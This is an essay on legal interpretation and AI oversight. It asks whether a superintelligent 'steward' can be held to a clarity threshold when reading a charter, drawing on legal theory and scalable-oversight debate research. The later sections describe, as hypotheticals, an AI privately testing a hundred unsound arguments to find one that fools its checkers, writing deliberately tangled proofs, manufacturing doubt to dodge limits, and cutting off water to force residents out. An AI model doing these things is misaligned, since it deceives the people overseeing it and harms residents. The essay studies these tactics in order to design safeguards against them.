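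Other critics think that losing uncertainty would itself be harmful. In *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, Weber (2021) accepts that a perfectly predictable legal system would be more efficient in a narrow sense but argues that it would undermine the rule of law. Mireille Hildebrandt values the openness of written language because it lets people contest what a rule means. According to Markou, Aidid and Alarie accuse some of their critics of defending complexity that makes lawyers an elite. The accusation is partly fair, because people who cannot afford a lawyer gain little from the freedom to contest a text. But even a fairer legal system could contain words whose meaning does not settle a new case.

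### When usage runs out

The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called this feature of language "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A general word has a core of cases to which everyone applies it and a penumbra of cases where competent speakers disagree or hesitate. Hart thought that judges must use discretion in the penumbra because existing law doesn't decide those cases.

The word "emergency" got its meaning from fires, floods, epidemics and wars. For most of history nobody could say with any confidence that a particular dam would probably fail within ten years, so people never had to decide whether to call such a danger an emergency. A superintelligent interpreter could read every recorded use of the word and establish that none of them settles the question. It could then propose extending the word to such dangers and give excellent reasons for doing so. But if a word's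 meaning depends on its use, more analysis cannot settle a case that existing use leaves open.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) argues that open texture need not defeat AI systems whose legal reasoning a computer can formally verify. Even where a term is open, a program could check that an argument covers all the required factors in the right order and that each step follows from the last. These checks would help with the steward's four hundred pages on "emergency". But the argument could pass them all and still depend on a disputed premise, such as "a probable disaster within ten years is an emergency".

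Endicott discusses a real dispute of this kind in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*. In *Garner v Burr* (1951), Lawrence Burr pulled a chicken coop with iron wheels along an English road behind a tractor. The law required vehicles to have pneumatic tyres so that they would not damage the roads. The magistrates decided that a chicken coop was not a "vehicle". The appeal court disagreed, because Parliament had evidently been concerned with anything that ran on wheels behind a tractor.

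Endicott supposes that the magistrates gave more weight to the principle that criminal laws should be unequivocal, and the appeal court gave more to the purpose of the statute. If the law did not require either weighting, the court could have decided for or against Burr without making a legal mistake. The appeal judges seem to have thought the word clearly applied, but Endicott notes that this doesn't show the law had settled the question. A more intelligent judge could explain both considerations better and still find nothing in the law that ranks them. In his earlier book, *Vagueness in Law* (2000), Endicott argues that the law itself is often vague, not only the language used to state it. This makes it harder to argue, as Dworkin does, that a judge can resolve a vague word by looking at the rest of the law.

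The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives another reason to expect gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his view that people can identify what the law is from "social facts alone", without deciding what it ought to be. If those facts don't settle whether an emergency can be slow, a moral argument may help the steward decide well, but it cannot show that the charter already contained the answer.

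Raz also argued, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), that some options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. His test is to improve one option slightly. Suppose that moving a town is neither better nor worse than leaving it in place. If the two options were equal, giving each family an extra hundred dollars to move would make moving better. Plausibly it would not, in which case the options are not equal. They involve different kinds of value, such as safety and attachment to a place, which may have no common scale.

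Ties may be as rare as Dworkin thinks, but incommensurability need not be. Dworkin wrote in 1978 that if a hard case has no right answer, the reason must be something like incommensurability and not an ordinary tie. He replied that a sceptic has to show that neither answer is better, and that being unsure which is better is not enough. This demand is fair but hard to meet. If a superintelligent interpreter searched for a common scale and failed to find one, that would be some evidence for Raz, though an even better interpreter might still find one.

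### A judge who knows everything and is still unsure

Even if every text had a right answer, a brilliant interpreter might not be certain of it. Cox (2023), in *The Uncertain Judge*, imagines a judge who knows all the relevant facts, laws and theories of how to decide cases but is not sure which theory is correct. If the theories give conflicting guidance, the judge cannot work out what to do by studying the statute further.

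In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) extends the point to machines. A self-driving car with perfect sensors might know exactly what would happen if it swerved towards one person to avoid hitting five, but its designers might still be unsure whether it should. She calls this normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about what one ought to do, which more facts and computing power do not necessarily remove.

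Suppose the steward is 60% confident that it should read its charter by purpose, and 40% confident that it should read it by ordinary meaning. If purpose is the right method, it puts the chance that "emergency" covers the dam at 0.9. If ordinary meaning is the right method, it puts the chance at 0.15. Its overall confidence is then

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.6

The steward has a best reading and may have used every tool of construction perfectly, but it still thinks there is a 40% chance that the reading is wrong. Kavanaugh argues that judges who use every tool almost always reach a best reading. Even if he is right about the steward, the clause would still be unclear by any ordinary standard, and the steward's 60% confidence would fall well short of a 0.9 threshold.

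Designers could make this uncertainty disappear by building the steward differently. Cox warns that designers usually have to fix a machine's objectives in advance, which can stop it from taking normative uncertainty into account. A steward built to interpret only by purpose would report 0.9 and move the town, while one built to interpret only by ordinary meaning would report 0.15 and leave the town where it is. Both would look more decisive than the steward that put the chance at 0.6, but neither would know more than it did. Fixing the theory of interpretation in advance is not inevitable, and a capable AI might reason well about which theory to trust. But the residents could not tell from its confidence alone whether it had resolved the uncertainty or its designers had left the uncertainty out.

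An interpreter can also be certain of an answer when the text does not determine one, as the appeal judges may have been about the chicken coop. If Endicott is right about such cases, training will not easily correct this. Developers can train a model to predict eclipses or court rulings by comparing its predictions with what happened. But if no court has applied a clause and its meaning does not settle the case, they have nothing to check the model's confidence against.

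### Making a text look settled

An interpreter can be persuasive without being right, or even confident in its own answer. In his 1950 attack on the canons of interpretation, Karl Llewellyn listed 28 pairs of opposing canons in two columns, "thrust" and "parry". Under one canon, for example, a court may not go beyond a statute's text, but under its counterpart the court may do so to carry out the statute's purpose. Another pair requires courts to give every word an effect but allows them to ignore words included by mistake.

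The steward could use both columns. If it wanted to move the town, it would argue that a safety clause should achieve its purpose, that a charter meant to last must cover dangers its drafters did not foresee, and that an exception should have a real effect. If it wanted to leave the town alone, it would argue that exceptions to a protection are narrow, that ordinary words have their ordinary meaning, and that drafters who want to grant a drastic power say so. Lawyers would consider all of these arguments respectable.

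A canon can be available to both sides and still suit one of them much better, so pairs of canons don't prove that both sides are always equally strong. In Martínez's study of plain-meaning disputes, most readers usually agreed on one reading, and courts usually chose it.

In *A Left Phenomenological Alternative to the Hart/Kelsen Theory of Legal Interpretation* (2008), Duncan Kennedy, a founder of the critical legal studies movement, describes how a reading comes to look settled. A judge may at first think the law requires one result but want another. The judge then does what Kennedy calls legal work, looking for precedents, principles and descriptions of the facts that make the law look different. This work may succeed so well that the preferred reading seems to have been there all along. If it fails, the judge cannot know whether the text was really clear or whether someone with more time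 or skill would have succeeded.

On Kennedy's account, judges often fail to give a text the meaning they want, so he does not claim that any text can be made to mean anything. But if success depends partly on time and skill, a superintelligent interpreter should succeed more often than any judge. *Ronald Dworkin and Duncan Kennedy* (2019) places the two men at arguably opposite poles of legal theory. Dworkin would expect more work by such an interpreter to reveal which reading is best, while Kennedy would expect it to make more readings look plausible. If Kennedy is right, an interpreter that worked equally hard for both sides would find fewer texts clear than judges do. It would report a clear text more often than they do only if it worked harder for one side.

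An interpreter's skill at persuasion also makes its audience's agreement weaker evidence that a text is clear. Suppose residents begin with even odds that a clause is clear. An ordinary lawyer who calls it clear convinces them 80% of the time when it is and 20% of the time when it isn't. If the lawyer convinces them, the odds that the clause is clear rise to four to one. Now suppose a superintelligent interpreter convinces them 99% of the time whether the clause is clear or not. The odds should then stay even when they are convinced, because they were just as likely to be convinced if the clause was unclear.

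The same skill can make a clear text look doubtful. Suppose the dam is cracking and will fail tonight. A steward that did not want to spend money on buses could argue that "emergency" is hard to define and that engineers have been wrong before, so the clause is unclear and must be given its less drastic reading. It could also cast doubt on a limit. If the charter forbids "removing" people from their homes, the steward could cut off the town's water and argue that it is unclear whether making people leave counts as removing them. It could even claim that the less drastic reading of a ban is the one that bans less. Drafters can prevent that last argument by stating that "less drastic" refers to what the steward does to people, but they cannot foresee every doubt a skilled interpreter might raise.

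### Clear to the people who live there

If the charter asks whether the steward finds "emergency" clear, the restraint rule may weaken as the steward becomes more capable. The steward might find right answers that people miss, become more confident for other reasons, or get better at defending whatever it has decided. Any of these changes would lead it to call the word clear more often, but only finding right answers would be a good reason to do so.

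The drafters could instead follow Re's idea of predictability and make the restraint rule depend on whether competent human readers find the clause clear. If the rule depended on the steward's own confidence, with a threshold of 0.9, an upgrade that raised that confidence from 0.6 to 0.99 would make the clause count as clear. But residents who were evenly divided before the upgrade would still be evenly divided after it, so under a rule based on human readers the clause would still be unclear.

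This stability depends on their reading the clause before the steward's arguments about it. The steward could also change the language over time. If its daily safety bulletins called every ten-year risk an "emergency", the next generation might think the word plainly covers the dam. The charter could refer to what the word meant when the drafters adopted the charter, but readers would then have to rely on old newspapers as well as their own sense of the language.

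The drawback of such a test is that it blocks some correct readings. Imagine a hundred disputed clauses, each of which would authorise something drastic if the steward's reading were right. Human readers find 20 of these readings clear, and the steward is at least 90% sure of those 20 and of 60 more. Suppose also that a wrong action is nine times as bad as a right one is good. If the steward is right about 95% of the extra 60, the human test blocks 57 correct readings to stop 3 wrong ones. That gives up 57 units of benefit to avoid 27 units of harm, so it would be better to trust the steward. If the steward is overconfident and right about only 80% of the 60, the test gives up 48 units of benefit to avoid 108 units of harm, so it would be better to keep the test. The break-even point is 90% accuracy, and the people relying on the steward would need some way of checking its arguments to know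 whether it was above or below that.

Blocking a reading also does less harm if the rule is meant to give fair warning. When the residents bought their houses, they could not have known about a meaning that only a superintelligent interpreter can find, even if it is correct. The steward can also ask the drafters to amend the clause to name dams like this one. But if the drafters refuse or take too long, people may die in a flood even though a correct reading of the charter would have let the steward move them.

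## Whether a clarity threshold can be enforced against a more capable interpreter

Suppose the charter lets the steward move the town only if competent human readers find that "emergency" clearly covers the dam. To enforce this, residents must be able to see when the steward relies on such a finding. They also need a standard they can apply without the steward's help, and a way to stop the steward that it cannot override.

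The finding should stay visible however clever the steward is, because nobody can empty a town in secret. The charter could require the steward to publish its reading before ordering any buses. A steward that wanted to avoid publishing might instead drive people out by neglecting the roads, so the duty to publish should depend on something residents can count, such as the number of households that leave in a month.

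People also remain able to stop the steward if they physically control the means of doing so. A ruling against the steward is only advice if the bus drivers and the police take orders from the steward. But if the buses cannot leave the depot without an outside body's signature, the steward has to get that signature, though it might try to persuade the drivers to leave without it.

The standard is much more vulnerable because the checkers have to decide whether the rival reading is reasonable partly by reading arguments from a steward that argues better than they do.

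### A hundred private attempts

Suppose an unsound argument has only a 5% chance of convincing the checkers. They will probably catch a steward that writes one such argument and submits it. But the steward could write 100, work out privately which of them would succeed, and submit only that one. If the arguments succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one would work is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

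The checkers would see one persuasive argument and never learn about the other 99.

| Unsound arguments the steward can try | Chance that at least one would convince the checkers |
|---|---|
| One | 5% |
| Three, independent | 14% |
| 100, independent | 99.4% |
| 100 in ten groups, each succeeding or failing as a whole | 40% |
| 100 that all succeed or fail together | 5% |

Real arguments are unlikely to be fully independent. Checkers who think exceptions to a protection should be narrow might reject every argument from the charter's purpose for the same reason. But a more inventive steward would find more kinds of argument, so this overlap becomes a weaker safeguard as the steward improves.

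The charter could allow only three submissions, but the steward could still test arguments before submitting them. Suppose it has a simulation of the checkers that approves 80% of the unsound arguments that would convince them and 10% of those that would not. An unsound argument that passes the simulation has a 30% chance of convincing the real checkers, and the steward needs to submit only one. Choosing the checkers by lot after the steward submits would make the simulation less accurate. If people control the steward's computers, they could also limit or record its drafting.

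Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, in effect tried a small version of this strategy on people. They had two AI debaters argue over who was guilty in detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies, or an early claim that anchors the reader. They tested each rewritten debate on six AI models and regenerated it until at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. In a study of 369 people who each judged one debate, these tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The screening probably makes ordinary rhetoric look more powerful than it is, but it also makes the experiment a better guide to an interpreter that tests its arguments before presenting them.

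More checkers help only if they make different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for a panel of K judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the panel's error, as a share of one judge's, is

[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.5 between them are worth fewer than two independent judges. In the study, the best three-judge panel of small language models was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single model.

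A rule could instead require the steward to publish all its attempts, but the checkers might then struggle to compare them. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that AI judges were less accurate when they had to pick a verified answer from a set containing four to seven flawed ones than when they compared it with a single flawed one. Some of that drop is expected, because each extra answer is another chance to choose wrongly. Even so, a list of 99 discarded arguments would warn the checkers that the steward had been searching for an argument.

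### Two strong debaters and a weaker judge

Research on "scalable oversight" addresses a related problem, how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In debate, a method proposed in 2018, two equally capable AIs argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Each can keep challenging a doubtful step until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, in theory, inspecting a very small part of the transcript can be enough for the judge.

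Experiments with people give this idea some support. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer and took questions. This is a reason not to let the steward be the checkers' only adviser, but 57.6% is still low, and random guessing would also have raised accuracy from the starting figure, to 50%.

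Voting raised these human judges' accuracy further, to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Discussing the debate among themselves did not improve it. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.4% but lowered that of a small model, Gemma-3-4b, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Training may matter more than a single debate, because an AI that earns rewards for convincing a judge learns the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team trained a model to solve maths problems for a weaker AI judge. Without an opponent, the model won more approval as its answers got worse. When a critic argued against each answer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge, and in early runs it won almost every exchange by writing at length. The team had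 to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer, which sometimes kept the critic from explaining a point properly.

These experiments used questions with known answers. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, came closer to disputes over clarity by using 15 appeals on which real judges had split. Four AI models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 AI judge set-ups decided the cases. The researchers assigned sides at random, so each advocate would have won about half the time if only the merits mattered. The stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. Against the weakest advocate, the strongest won between 63% and over 90% of the time. Better arguments should sometimes win a close case, so these figures do not measure error, but they suggest that a steward facing a much weaker opponent would win many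 disputes it should lose.

Debate also seems to work less well as the gap in ability widens. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time when the supervised system was 400 Elo points stronger than its overseer. In chess, where Elo ratings originated, a gap that large gives the stronger player about ten of every eleven game points. The estimated success rate fell further for even stronger systems.

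### Arguments too tangled to check

An honest opponent may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*, after it came up in their debate experiments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues illustrate it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) with a huge number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that each range contains no factor. One of the claims about the ranges must be false, but neither debater can tell which.

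The steward's four-hundred-page proof that "emergency" is clear could have the same fault. A rival might be sure that a reasonable resident could read the word differently and still be unable to find the page where the proof goes wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution changes the opponent's job. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, does not have to find the false one and instead gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then point to a probability that is too high or too low. If neither AI can find a flaw, the estimator wins, so the prover gains nothing by making an argument impossible to follow. They prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing vastly more computing power. (An early version of the main theorem contained an error, which the July 2026 version corrects.)

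The method rejects some correct arguments too. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if small errors in the steps of its argument would not overturn it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect many legal arguments to meet this condition because such arguments combine many pieces of evidence. That is plausible for an argument from a survey of how people use "emergency", but less so for a chain of deductions from the charter's structure.

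Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, improved the guarantee so that it holds for each question and not just on average. They imagine an AI that claims most of the 99 papers on a subject support some method. If it says that two-thirds do, but there is actually no majority, it must have misreported at least a sixth of the 99 papers. A random check of the papers it relies on then has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing it, and ten checks would expose it about 94% of the time. If it says that 50 of the 99 do, a single false entry could create the majority, and a random check might have only a one-in-fifty chance of finding it. Under Li and colleagues' rules, the AI loses if its opponent shows that the argument is this fragile.

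Checking also gets harder as the chain of arguments gets longer. If each paper's support depended on another argument of the same kind, a check through two levels would succeed one time in sixteen, and a check through five levels about one time in a thousand. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgments as a black box.

Nobody has yet shown that the prover-estimator method works in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to use it, but the estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve, and the prover's smaller claims often drifted away from the original claim. They do not consider this a refutation of the method, and they did not test deliberately tangled arguments.

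The theory also assumes that each claim is true or false, but "this clause is clear" may be neither in a borderline case. Still, a clarity finding suits debate well in one respect, because the opponent has to defend only one rival reading.

### A list, a paid rival and a page limit

The drafters could settle some readings before the steward starts work. The charter might say that a dam is an emergency if independent engineers expect it to fail within thirty days, and is not one if they expect it to stand for a year. Arguing about the word "emergency" would then not change the result for a dam that will probably last several years. The steward would have a reason to dispute the engineering instead, so people would need their own measurements. A list of settled cases also leaves gaps, such as a dam with six months left, and can't cover a danger that nobody foresaw.

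For unlisted dangers, the charter could assign a second AI to defend the rival reading. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that a critic cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of five pairings of AI models on coding and logic problems. One independent critique gave most of the benefit. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to treat its objections as evidence without checking them.

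The rival would therefore need to be about as capable as the steward, which makes it expensive, and residents would have to check what it told them. If the same company trained both systems, they might also miss the same readings. A rival paid only for finding doubt would call "emergency" unclear even if the dam were cracking. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic could agree with the answer. A charter could similarly pay the rival for conceding a point that the checkers later confirm.

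The drafters could also make a long proof of clarity count against clarity. India's Supreme Court applies a similar rule when someone asks a court to review its own judgment for an "error apparent on the face of the record". *Error Which Has To Be Detected By Long Drawn Process Of Reasoning* (Ashok KM, 2023) reports that an error does not qualify if finding it takes a long process of reasoning. Under a charter with this rule, if a steward needed four hundred pages to show that no reasonable resident could disagree about "emergency", the length of the proof would be strong evidence that the word was unclear.

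Length is a crude measure, however. A conclusion drawn from 400 pages of independent examples of how people use the word could hold even if many of the examples were wrong. An argument with 40 steps that must all be right has about a 45% chance of being sound if each step independently has a 98% chance of being right. Li and colleagues' work supports a rule against fragile arguments more than a rule against long ones, but residents would find fragility harder to measure, and they could apply a page limit without the steward's help.

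A page limit would wrongly count some texts as unclear. Tax rules can have one reasonable reading that takes an expert hours to establish, and Justice Kagan needed the sentencing guidelines and some arithmetic in *Pulsifer*. The steward could also shorten its argument by leaving out the reasons for a disputed premise. But residents are more likely to notice "a probable disaster within ten years is an emergency" on page one than on page 312. A short argument can also be dishonest, since the steward could search privately for the most persuasive two pages. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), AI judges accepted 36% to 39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when given a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when the explanation had no content.

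### Limits that need no finding of clarity

Some limits would apply even if everyone agreed that "emergency" covered the dam. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests why the drafters might want such limits. It argues that debate, with further research, could do much to make an AI system safe in low-stakes settings, where no single mistake does great harm. That argument does not cover removing a town by force, where a single mistake could do great harm.

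The charter could make the steward wait sixty days before any forced removal. If the dam has a 7% chance of failing each year, or about 52% over ten years, the wait carries a 1.2% risk that the dam fails before anyone moves. A two-year wait would raise that risk to about 14%. A short delay therefore adds little risk for this dam, and it gives residents time to consult engineers or go to court. It would be useless for a dam that will fail tonight, and it doesn't help the checkers if they are still as easy to persuade after sixty days.

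A reversibility rule would let the steward move people only if they could return. The steward might have to leave every house standing, keep the water and power connected, and let each family keep its keys. Residents could verify these conditions without interpreting "emergency", but if the charter said only "reversible", the steward could argue about that word too. The rule would also require the steward to maintain an empty town in the path of a flood, and even then some losses would be hard to reverse. After two years, the school may have lost its teachers and people may have jobs elsewhere.

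The strictest limit would be to require each household's consent, because the steward could then not use force however well it argued about the charter. Some people would stay and drown, including children who had no say. A town vote would avoid giving every household a veto, but it would let a majority force out the rest. Under either rule, a steward that could not convince legal experts might still frighten residents into leaving, so they would need advice from someone the steward does not control.

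### When the threshold stops a steward that is right

People may die because of a strict threshold even if the steward is honest and correct. The steward may recognize that the dam is more dangerous than anyone thinks and read the charter correctly, yet fail to persuade checkers who cannot follow its evidence. An opponent with property to protect could also block the steward by keeping a single doubt unresolved.

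More careful checking doesn't remove this drawback. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a review in which a person checks parts of an AI's argument one at a time. The person rejects the claim at the first failed check, or if the checks run out before the evidence reaches a preset threshold. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to get through, but also gives a true claim another chance to fail because the AI answers badly or the person makes a mistake.

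Suppose each check catches an unsound argument 25% of the time and wrongly rejects a sound one 3% of the time. An unsound argument then has a 6% chance of passing ten checks, and a sound one has a 74% chance. With twenty checks, the chances fall to 0.3% and 54%, so the review blocks nearly half of the steward's sound proposals.

Whether the checks are worthwhile depends on how often the steward's arguments are unsound. If acting on an unsound argument does nine times as much harm as acting on a sound one does good, ten checks prevent more harm than the good they block once about 3% of the steward's proposals are unsound. But residents cannot learn the steward's error rate just by counting how often its arguments persuade them. Until they have better evidence, the 3% threshold is low enough to justify checking drastic proposals, but not every road closure.

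Allowing resubmission would rescue some of an honest steward's sound proposals that failed through bad luck, but it would also give a dishonest steward extra attempts. The charter could permit resubmission only with new evidence about the dam, which is easier to verify than a new argument about the word.

Mistaken restraint would be less dangerous if the steward could still lower the reservoir and warn people while the dispute continued. If the dam were about to fail that night, these measures might not be enough. The charter would then need an exception that people could apply within hours, perhaps when two independent engineers report that the wall is moving. But a steward that wanted to escape the threshold would have a reason to make its other plans look like emergencies.
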